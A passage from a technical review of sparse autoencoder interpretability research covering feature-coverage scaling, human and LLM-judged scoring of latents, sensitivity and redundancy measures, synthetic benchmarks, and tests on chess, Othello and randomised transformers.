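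Now suppose that the loss on each feature falls gradually, as n^(−β), and that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). In the best solution, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total loss, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). The number of features with at least one latent then depends on which exponent is larger:

- If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*.
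- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the second exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

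Whether this happens in language models depends on the shape of their features. When points lay on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAE probably used two latents per axis, one for each direction. A circle would then take up about four latents, however large the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, and see this result as the strongest argument that the problem doesn't arise in language models.

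The value of α is just as uncertain. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing frequency of the *i*th most active latent fell roughly as i^(−0.74) and i^(−0.57). The paper gives a corresponding α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but this appears to be a mistake. Its own formula sets the exponent to −(1+α), which would make α negative, about −0.3 to −0.4. These frequencies therefore don't support the pessimistic case, though latents may not match features closely enough for the frequencies to determine α.

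The coverage test on Claude doesn't distinguish the two cases either. In the model, the frequency below which a dictionary stops finding features falls as N^(−(1+α)) in the first case and as N^(−(1+β)) in the second. A cut-off near 1/N, like the one Templeton and colleagues observed, fits either case if its exponent, α or β, is close to zero.

A more direct check is to look for latents that point in nearly the same direction, as many latents on one small curve should. In some Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one dictionary of about 262,000 and found that every neighbour was dead. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters. They speculate that the SAE may have started to divide a curve and then lost one latent of each pair.

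In an SAE on the vision model InceptionV1, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, which could be pieces of a curve or duplicates. The Gemma result makes it unlikely that simple curves such as circles take up much of those dictionaries. It doesn't rule out higher-dimensional features, because thousands of latents can spread over a sphere in eight dimensions without most of them having such close neighbours.

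## Rating features by people and by language models

In the earliest studies, people judged which latents were interpretable. Language models now do most of the rating, because a person can rate a few hundred latents but a dictionary may have millions.

### A blinded human rating

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgement. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents from their dictionary of 4,096 alongside neurons from the same model, without knowing which were which. The team had removed 168 latents that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, so his ratings apply to the other 89%.

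Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if a rater sees only their strongest examples. To avoid this, the team divided each unit's range of strengths into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from across the range. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the whole unit, then scored intervals separately against it. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, adding up four main ratings:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
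- how well the activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well the unit's effect on the next token fits it (0–3)
- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

A unit with some inconsistent effects on the next token could receive one extra point if those effects were clearly weaker than the consistent ones. Units with full marks for their effects couldn't receive this point, so the maximum score was 14.

The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't suggest what the neuron represented. The small sample can't explain a gap this large, but a single rater, who was also an author, gave all the scores, and the model had one layer.

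The interpretations fitted intervals of strong firing better than weak ones. The team suggested that a latent's direction might be at a slight angle to the feature's, which would make the latent fire weakly on unrelated text.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard automated method in 2023. A language model, the explainer, reads passages on which a unit fires and writes a short description of the unit. A second model, the judge, is given only the description and some new passages, and predicts the unit's activations on them. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

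In the original version, called simulation, the judge predicts a strength from 0 to 10 for every token. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), GPT-4 wrote each description from five 64-token passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Correlation ignores overall scale, so if the true strengths are 0, 0, 2 and 4, predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 10 get a perfect score of 1. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more.

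Bricken and colleagues used simulation with Claude in both roles, and again latents scored much better than neurons. They also tested whether the same descriptions predicted a unit's effect on the model's output. Given a description and a token, Claude predicted whether the unit made that token more likely to come next. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is extra evidence because the autoencoder's training never used the model's output.

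Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on one context of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500–25,000 at 2023 prices. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, proposed two cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Each test took about 4 seconds on five examples, while simulation took 74.

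The tests measure different kinds of accuracy. For example, suppose a latent fires on the word "the" in mathematical text. The description "mathematical text" would score well in detection because it picks out the right passages, but badly in fuzzing because it doesn't identify the right tokens. The description "the word 'the'" would score well in fuzzing, where every passage activates the latent, but badly in detection, because most English passages contain the word. Simulation requires the right passages, the right tokens and some idea of the activation strengths, but only if the test includes passages where the latent is inactive. Paulo and colleagues point out that simulation tests traditionally left these passages out.

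Testing a description only on passages where the latent fires favours descriptions that are too broad. Zhang and Wang cite an example from Gao and colleagues, in which a latent fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" covers every firing, so it can score well even though the latent doesn't fire on most uses of the word.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the tests with human scores and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. By this standard, fuzzing and detection do about as well as simulation or better, though they take less compute. Language-model judges have improved since then. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as people 97.3% of the time in a detection test, though the correlation was only 0.74. The correlation between its scores and those of the larger GPT-5 ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on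 the SAE method.

Agreement between judges doesn't make scores from different studies comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance in scores. Even within one pipeline, Karvonen and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between SAE designs in their SAEBench benchmark. Interpretability scores can also conflict with measures of reconstruction. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between loss recovered and interpretability scores on SAEBench's dictionaries, and −0.88 among dictionaries with 4,096 latents.

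### How a wrong description can score well

Zhang and Wang describe a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. Both are rare, so it fires on about 0.01% of tokens. It has a 90% chance of never firing in a random sample of 1,000 tokens. If it never fires, a judge who always answers "doesn't fire" is right every time, whatever the description.

The table shows how three descriptions of this latent would score in three tests if the judge followed each description perfectly and no passage mentioned Venice.

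| Description | Random text, latent never fires | 10 silent passages, 5 on Socrates, 5 on Los Angeles | 10 silent passages, 10 on Socrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Venice" | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A purely random sample can't even rule out "Venice". Detection tests generally avoid this problem by including passages on which the latent fires. *Sparse Transformer*, for instance, uses ten active and ten silent passages for each neuron, so guessing scores 50%. Scores averaged 86.6% for neurons in its sparse model and 60.5% for those in a dense model with the same prediction loss.

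A description that omits a weaker trigger can still score well on a balanced test. *Sparse Transformer* chooses active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires on them. If the example latent fired at strength 9 on Socrates and 1 on Los Angeles, and the two were equally common, only about one active passage in ten would mention Los Angeles. The description "Socrates" would then score about 95%. If the explainer were also given only the strongest examples, its input would contain no evidence that the latent fires on Los Angeles.

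*ScopeSAE* (2026) relies even more heavily on top examples. It gives GPT-4o a latent's strongest contexts and asks for a description and a score at once, so the description is never used to predict activations on new text. Lamsiyah and colleagues count selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for a label, and successful prediction on unseen passages, with and without the latent active, as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require tests on near misses that separate the latent from similar ones. A carelessly designed test may also contain patterns that give away the answer, a problem that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines.

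The middle row of the table shows a problem that better sampling can't fix. "Socrates or Los Angeles" is a correct description and deserves full marks, but the latent is still polysemantic. As Zhang and Wang argue, these scores measure whether someone can put a latent's behaviour into words, which is different from whether it represents a single concept. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is monosemantic. (Latents from randomised models can score well too, which is a separate problem.)

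### Does the latent fire when it should?

Even a balanced test starts from passages on which the latent fires, so it may not reveal relevant passages on which the latent fails to fire. If a latent seems to represent harmful requests, a researcher would want to know whether it fires on nearly all such requests or only some. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples.

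The team showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a latent and asked for ten more like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the latent fires. They left the latent's description out of the prompt because, if a latent labelled "watermelon" doesn't fire on a new sentence about watermelons, the fault could be in the latent or in the label. When they tried adding automatic descriptions, the latents fired less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

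They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 fired often enough to test and still fired on shortened passages. The correlation between sensitivity and an automated interpretability score was only 0.24. Among the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 (2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer. Most latents with high interpretability scores therefore did well on this test too.

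A low sensitivity score could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable text. To check this, human annotators rated 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with real activating passages and with text written for other latents. They rated 79% of the 62 passages "indistinguishable" from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages, and rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". This is good evidence that the low scores reflect the latents rather than the generated text.

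Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Across 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with about a million. A typical latent failed to fire on about one suitable passage in 14 in the smaller dictionaries and one in seven in the largest. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire. It also appeared in all seven SAE designs in SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a fixed size, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

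Absorption, which is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, probably explains part of the decline. The size of the decline is less certain because the filters removed 51% of latents at the smaller size but 79% at the largest. The filters excluded rare latents and those that need a long context, so the figures cover only the more common and probably simpler ones.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looked at latents that fire on a noun but stop firing when an adjective is added. Their interpretability scores showed only a weak tendency to be lower than those of latents that kept firing, so ordinary interpretability scores do little to reveal latents with this problem.

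### Scores for the most active latents

An average score also counts every latent equally, however active it is. Smith and colleagues had weighted scores by firing frequency, while Zhang and Wang use a measure they call dominance, which is a latent's share of the total strength on a token:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

If three latents are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance on that token is 60%, 30% and 10%. Averaging over tokens gives each latent's mean dominance. In the median SAE studied, the ten latents that fired most often made up 7.8% of the total strength. Ten average latents in a dictionary of 16,384 would make up 0.06%.

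The study covers more than 600 SAEs. For each one, the researchers sorted the latents into four quarters by mean dominance and sampled 20 from each. The language model Mistral-7B described each latent from its 20 strongest passages, with an instruction to use at most 15 words so that it couldn't list many unrelated triggers. (It didn't obey very well, and the descriptions averaged about 23 words.)

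As the judge, Mistral-7B then used the description to rank three new passages by how strongly the latent fired on them. The latent fired strongly on one, moderately on another, and weakly or not at all on the third. An answer counted only if all three were in the right order, which random guessing would achieve one time in six (about 17%).

This ranking test checks whether a description is right about how strongly a feature fires, which yes-or-no tests can't do. Zhang and Wang constructed 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and another that differed only in swapping the strong and moderate cases. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, for 67 with predicting strengths on a coarse scale, and for at most 22 with the yes-or-no tests.

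On real SAEs, the judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. Accuracy was lower for the dominant quarter in 65.2% of SAEs. The gap was statistically significant in five of the seven designs, though only barely for P-anneal, a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty changes during training.

| Design | Dominant quarter | Difference from the rest (points) | Median L0, as a share of activation dimensions |
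|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 5% |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 5% |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 21% |
| ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 (not significant) | 53% |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 (not significant) | 127% |

The two exceptions are also the least sparse. The typical Gated SAE had more active latents than the activation has dimensions, so its code was hardly sparse. Zhang and Wang attribute this to training settings they carried over from other models, and they expect the deficit to appear in these designs too at a lower L0. On synthetic data, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs did have a significant deficit, but only 3 of 15 Gated SAEs did.

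A gap of 2.3 points is small, and the large number of SAEs is what makes it statistically clear. It survived several checks:

- **Longer descriptions:** On 28 SAEs, the gap was 4.5 points with a 15-word limit, 4.1 with 30 words and 4.8 with 60.
- **Firing frequency:** Comparing dominant latents with others that fired about equally often left a gap of 2.1 points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.1.
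- **Other models:** On six SAEs, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer, judge or both. The average deficit remained in every combination but ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points.
- **Known concepts:** On 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data, dominant latents were slightly more likely to fire when their best-matching concept was absent. This check used no language model.

The gap did not appear in every model. It reversed in the SAEs the researchers trained on GPT-2 small, where dominant latents scored 2.7 points higher. On the larger Qwen3 models, dominant latents scored lower in between 42% and 50% of SAEs, no more than chance would produce, compared with 75% on Gemma 2 9B.

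The result may also depend on the test. A yes-or-no test showed essentially no gap on two SAEs where the ranking test showed gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points. Zhang and Wang plausibly attribute this to a weakness of yes-or-no scoring. But a latent could represent one clear concept and still vary in strength for reasons that a short description leaves out. It would then score badly on the ranking test without being polysemantic.

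The 17% baseline may also be too low. The paper gives the correct answer in the main test as A, B, C and doesn't mention shuffling the passages. If the passages always appeared in that order, a judge that tends to rank items as listed would score well above 17% without using the description. This alone wouldn't explain why dominant latents score lower, but it would make the 61.8% look more impressive than it is.

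Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only a share of latent strength, and some dense latents fire constantly with almost no effect on predictions. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, in many sparse dictionaries of small models, short descriptions predict the strength of the most active latents slightly less well than that of other latents.

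### Near-duplicates and sharding

Rating latents one at a time can't show that two of them represent the same thing. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Across 95,206 pairs, latents with closer directions tended to have more similar descriptions (rank correlation 0.42), so cosine similarity is a reasonable but loose guide to whether two latents have similar meanings.

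The researchers excluded latents that never fired in their sample and counted the redundant partners of each remaining one. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many partners as the average active latent, with a 95% interval of 1.51 to 1.74. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of SAEs. But redundancy was rare even in the dominant quarter, where only 0.2% to 3.8% of latents had any redundant partner, depending on the design. Redundancy was worst in ReLU SAEs trained on very small models.

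Some redundant latents fire on the same tokens and are nearly copies. Others have similar decoder directions but different encoder rows, so they fire in different contexts but add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. For example, a dictionary might have several latents for colour, each firing only when colour appears in a particular kind of sentence. Explaining the model's output would then involve a different latent for each kind of sentence, even if colour played the same role in all of them.

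Their main example comes from a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the small model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". The two latents' decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder rows have a similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only 7 times.

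To test whether the two latents affect the model similarly, the researchers added each latent's decoder direction to the residual stream on 18 prompts where neither latent was active, such as "The organization has one clear". This raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by an average of 0.56 and 0.61, respectively. The mean effect was 0.47 higher than that of two control latents matched for firing frequency. The two latents therefore have a similar effect in this setting, but the researchers chose the prompts after finding that "aim" responded, and they measured only that word's score.

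Sharding is distinct from absorption, but it is harder to tell apart from ordinary feature splitting. In another of the paper's examples, one latent fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she", and their decoder similarity is 0.76. Distinguishing singular from plural pronouns helps predict a verb, so a researcher might want both latents.

Sharding also seems to be uncommon. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired on largely separate tokens, but this is weak evidence by itself because 80% of control pairs with dissimilar directions did too. Depending on L0, 2.6% to 3.8% of redundant pairs both fired on largely separate tokens and had clearly different encoder rows. GPT-5.6 Sol read the activating text for some of these candidates and for matched controls, without being told which were which. It consistently found two variants of one broader concept in 13.3% of the candidate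 pairs and 3.3% of the controls, but more than half of the pairs in each group had too little text to judge.

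## Tests with known features and random networks

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check the scores described so far against them. Instead, they use two kinds of control. In the first, they generate data from features they have chosen, train a dictionary on the data, and see whether it finds those features. In the second, they build a null model by randomising the language model or part of the dictionary, and see how well it scores. If the null model scores nearly as well as the original, a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found what the language model learned.

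### Recovering a known dictionary

Conjecture's synthetic test in 2022 had two features for every dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32, the ratio of latents to dimensions in many dictionaries for language models. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were present at a time. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it had the right size and the right sparsity. To measure recovery, the researchers took each feature's highest cosine similarity to any latent's direction.

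When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three designs explained roughly 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of latents per activation leaves fewer other decompositions for training to settle on. TopK may also need the right *k*, since its recovery fell sharply at a higher *k* in the 128-feature experiment above.

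The second version had a long tail of rare features, which is probably more realistic. The most common features were present in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

Rare and common features count equally in these percentages. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99% of all feature occurrences in the data, but the 7–9% recovered by the other three would account for only 50–59%.

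One reason to be cautious about applying this result to language models is that 71% isn't a very high score. The data contained no noise, so the correct dictionary with the correct strengths would have explained all the variance, and the same researchers' SAEs explained 85% on Gemma 2 2B. The test shows that an SAE can reconstruct data moderately well without finding the features, but by itself it is weaker evidence that this can happen when the reconstruction is good.

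The second reason is crowding. Suppose 20 features are present at strength 1, and an encoder reads each feature by taking the dot product of its direction and the activation. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude 0.1 or so, so the 20 features shift the reading of an absent feature by about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. With 3,180 absent features, about 40 would then read above 1, the strength of a feature that is present. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation with 73,728 random directions and 160 active features gives a typical error of 0.26 and only about five false readings above 1.

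Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. Correlation would make it harder, but the extra room in a real model would make it easier, so it isn't obvious which effect is larger. (The calculation for Gemma assumes that its features point in random directions and that an SAE's L0 is the true number of active features, and neither may be right.)

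### A larger synthetic benchmark

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make synthetic data resemble activations more closely. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent cannot be present together. For instance, "golden retriever" could be present only if "dog" was, and could not be present with "poodle". Features in different trees are also correlated, but more weakly.

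Features overlap much less in the benchmark than in the test with 3,200 features. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, compared with roughly 0.35 for random directions in the smaller test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would cause a similar amount of overlap in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, and measured how well each latent's firing matched the presence of its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the data poorly. Supervised probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974, so a simple readout could detect the features. As in the first-letter test on Gemma, a higher L0 meant fewer misses but more false alarms.

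The data are sums of single directions by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs and how researchers train them are at fault, and that not every failure can be blamed on language models representing concepts in some other way. This seems right for the benchmark, but failures on real models may have a different cause. They admit that nobody knows how to set the number of features, their overlap or their correlations to match a real model. Part of the shortfall may also come from the SAEs having a quarter as many latents as there are features, though the authors consider that realistic and think a good method should handle it.

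A Matching Pursuit SAE explained the most variance on the benchmark but recovered features poorly, which would have been hard to discover without known features. This SAE chooses its latents one at a time. It takes the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the SAE explained even more variance, but its latents got worse. The features then overlap more, so some latent nearly always points towards whatever remains, even when the remainder comes only from interference between features.

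Synthetic benchmarks don't settle which design is best, either. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on this benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. At *k* = 20, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. BatchTopK at *k* = 100 explained 89% of the variance, but its average similarity was only 0.49. This weakens the objection that features are missed only when reconstruction is mediocre.

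The two teams used different training settings and scores. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all the true features, including those that a small dictionary has no room for, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each latent with one feature. Their main comparison also left out the plain TopK design.

### Checking the scores themselves

Researchers can also use known features to test a benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, where their true quality can be calculated, and compared that quality with their results on synthetic versions of tests from SAEBench. A useful score should be higher for SAEs that match the true features better.

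Two of the tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, switch off latents and measure how this affects classifiers for particular concepts. Scores on spurious correlation removal became negatively correlated with true quality when the test switched off many latents. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on both tests fell during training when the tests switched off 500 latents, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

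Sparse probing did better, especially a newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5. Automated interpretability scores need this check most, but they can't go through it because a synthetic feature has no text for a language model to describe.

### When recovery is possible

Theory can show when an algorithm should succeed, provided that the data meet certain conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts recovery as full only if the latents' strengths equal the true features' strengths, apart from their order and any extra latents that stay at zero. Its analysis assumes that features are independent and equally common, but many features in text are neither, such as a language and the words that belong to it.

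Even with the right dictionary, an activation may have more than one sparse explanation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that ruling this out requires some condition on the directions, such as low coherence, where coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them. A standard result in sparse coding says that, without noise, a combination of *k* directions is the only one that sparse if

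k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In 100 dimensions, any arrangement of 3,200 directions has a coherence of at least about 0.098. Even the best arrangement therefore guarantees recovery only when at most five features are active, while Korznikov and colleagues used 20. TopK still recovered almost all their equally common features. The formula covers the worst possible combination of features, and most combinations are easier, so recovery can succeed even when the condition isn't met.

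*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* adds that such guarantees apply only to the full sparse coding search, which an SAE's simple encoder may be unable to match. Matching Pursuit has a more powerful encoder but did worse. These findings are compatible because a better search finds better strengths when the dictionary is right, but during training it can also make a wrong dictionary reconstruct well, which weakens the training signal that would correct it.

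*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training method can recover all the features, even when there are more of them than dimensions, if the data follow the paper's statistical model. The method controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias. Its practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, gives different groups of latents different target frequencies. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this version recovered 100% of the features in a synthetic test when the targets covered the features' real frequencies, and 3.9% when they didn't. For a language model, researchers would have to choose the targets without knowing those frequencies.

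### The shape of a concept

The synthetic tests above all assume that a feature is a direction. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Projecting Assumptions* and asked which arrangements of concepts each SAE design can detect.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. For example, three concepts might have activations that form small clusters along one line, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A flat boundary can separate the nearest or farthest cluster from the other two, but any latent that fires on the middle cluster must also fire on at least one of its neighbours.

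A TopK latent fires only if its value is among the k largest, so the region where it fires can have a more complicated shape. TopK works best when concepts lie at different angles from the origin. It also uses the same number of latents for every activation, which suits concepts that all need about the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on clusters of artificial points. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 for one that it couldn't. They then tested five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than its number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better because they can use more latents for some clusters than for others.

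The team then designed an SAE to handle both cases. SpaDE gives each latent a point wᵢ in activation space, called a prototype, and calculates the strengths from the activation's distance to these points:

f(x) = sparsemax(s), where sᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖²

Sparsemax subtracts one threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the resulting strengths add up to 1. If three scores are −0.1, −0.3 and −2, the threshold is −0.7 and the strengths are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. This divides the total strength among nearby prototypes and gives distant ones zero.

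SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 for both clusters in the two-dimensional test, for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for several of ten image classes in the vision model DINOv2.

SpaDE also makes assumptions about the data. All the concepts in these tests exclude one another, so each data point belongs to a single cluster, which suits a method based on distance. Superposition, however, concerns features that occur together and add up. The authors acknowledge this limitation and don't recommend SpaDE as the best design in general. Their experiments do show that an SAE may have no latent for a concept because of the concept's shape, even when the model represents it.

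### Chess and Othello

Board games are a middle case between artificial data and language. The transformer is real and has learned from data, but researchers know much of what it needs to represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses one transformer trained on 16 million human chess games and another on 20 million random Othello games. Both models were given only lists of moves, not board positions. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without tracking the pieces.

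The researchers listed every possible combination of piece and square, such as "a knight on f3". This gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways:

- Coverage takes the single latent that best detects each property and averages these latents' F1 scores.
- Board reconstruction first finds the latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property. It then predicts that the property holds whenever any of its latents fires, and compares the predicted board with the real one.

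An SAE can do well on the second measure and badly on the first. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and three latents each detect it in a different kind of position, covering 40, 35 and 25 of the 100 with no false positives. Together they identify all 100, but the best single latent finds only 40, for an F1 of 0.57.

The study included a null model with random weights and, at the other end, supervised linear probes. These were the best results for pieces on squares:

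| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between random and trained models is very large, so SAEs can find structure that a model learned. The low coverage suggests that SAEs usually split a property among several latents instead of representing it with a single one. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored better than those with 4,096 on the new measures, coverage and reconstruction, but about the same on the usual ones, L0 and loss recovered.

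This success may not carry over to language, where researchers have no such list of properties to check against.

### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the equivalent test on language models and got a very different result. They trained TopK SAEs on the open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

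- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a model randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- the model as it was before any training
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation

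For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents and then took the fuzzing test, judging whether the right tokens were marked. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The trained and randomised models were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The pattern persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size and sparsity on a smaller model.

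They also found a measure that separates the models. For each latent, let qₜ be the share of its total strength that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples. The entropy is

H = −Σₜ qₜ log₂ qₜ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it tended to stay low. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "trainers" and another on "papers", while a latent in the trained version responded to phrases about economic development.

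High entropy alone isn't enough, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. The trained model differed because some of its latents fired on many different tokens and could still be predicted from a description. Averaging interpretability scores over all latents hides this group, since a latent for a single word is usually as easy to describe.

An obvious objection is that a random transformer still has something to find. Even a random embedding gives each token its own fixed vector, and the residual stream carries this vector forward. Heap and colleagues show why random weights needn't destroy such structure. Suppose that x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

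Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same features are present at the same strengths. An SAE could learn the new directions, and its latents would fire on the same words.

A transformer also contains nonlinear steps, so the team passed artificial data through small random MLPs. SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when they contained superposed features. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in the text. The authors leave open which effect explains their main result.

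The objection is valid, but it limits the conclusion more than it refutes the study. SAEs trained on a random transformer probably find real regularities in text, mostly the identity of words. They can't find anything the transformer learned to compute, because it learned nothing. Either kind of latent could produce a good average interpretability score. Heap and colleagues don't claim anything stronger, and they say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones.

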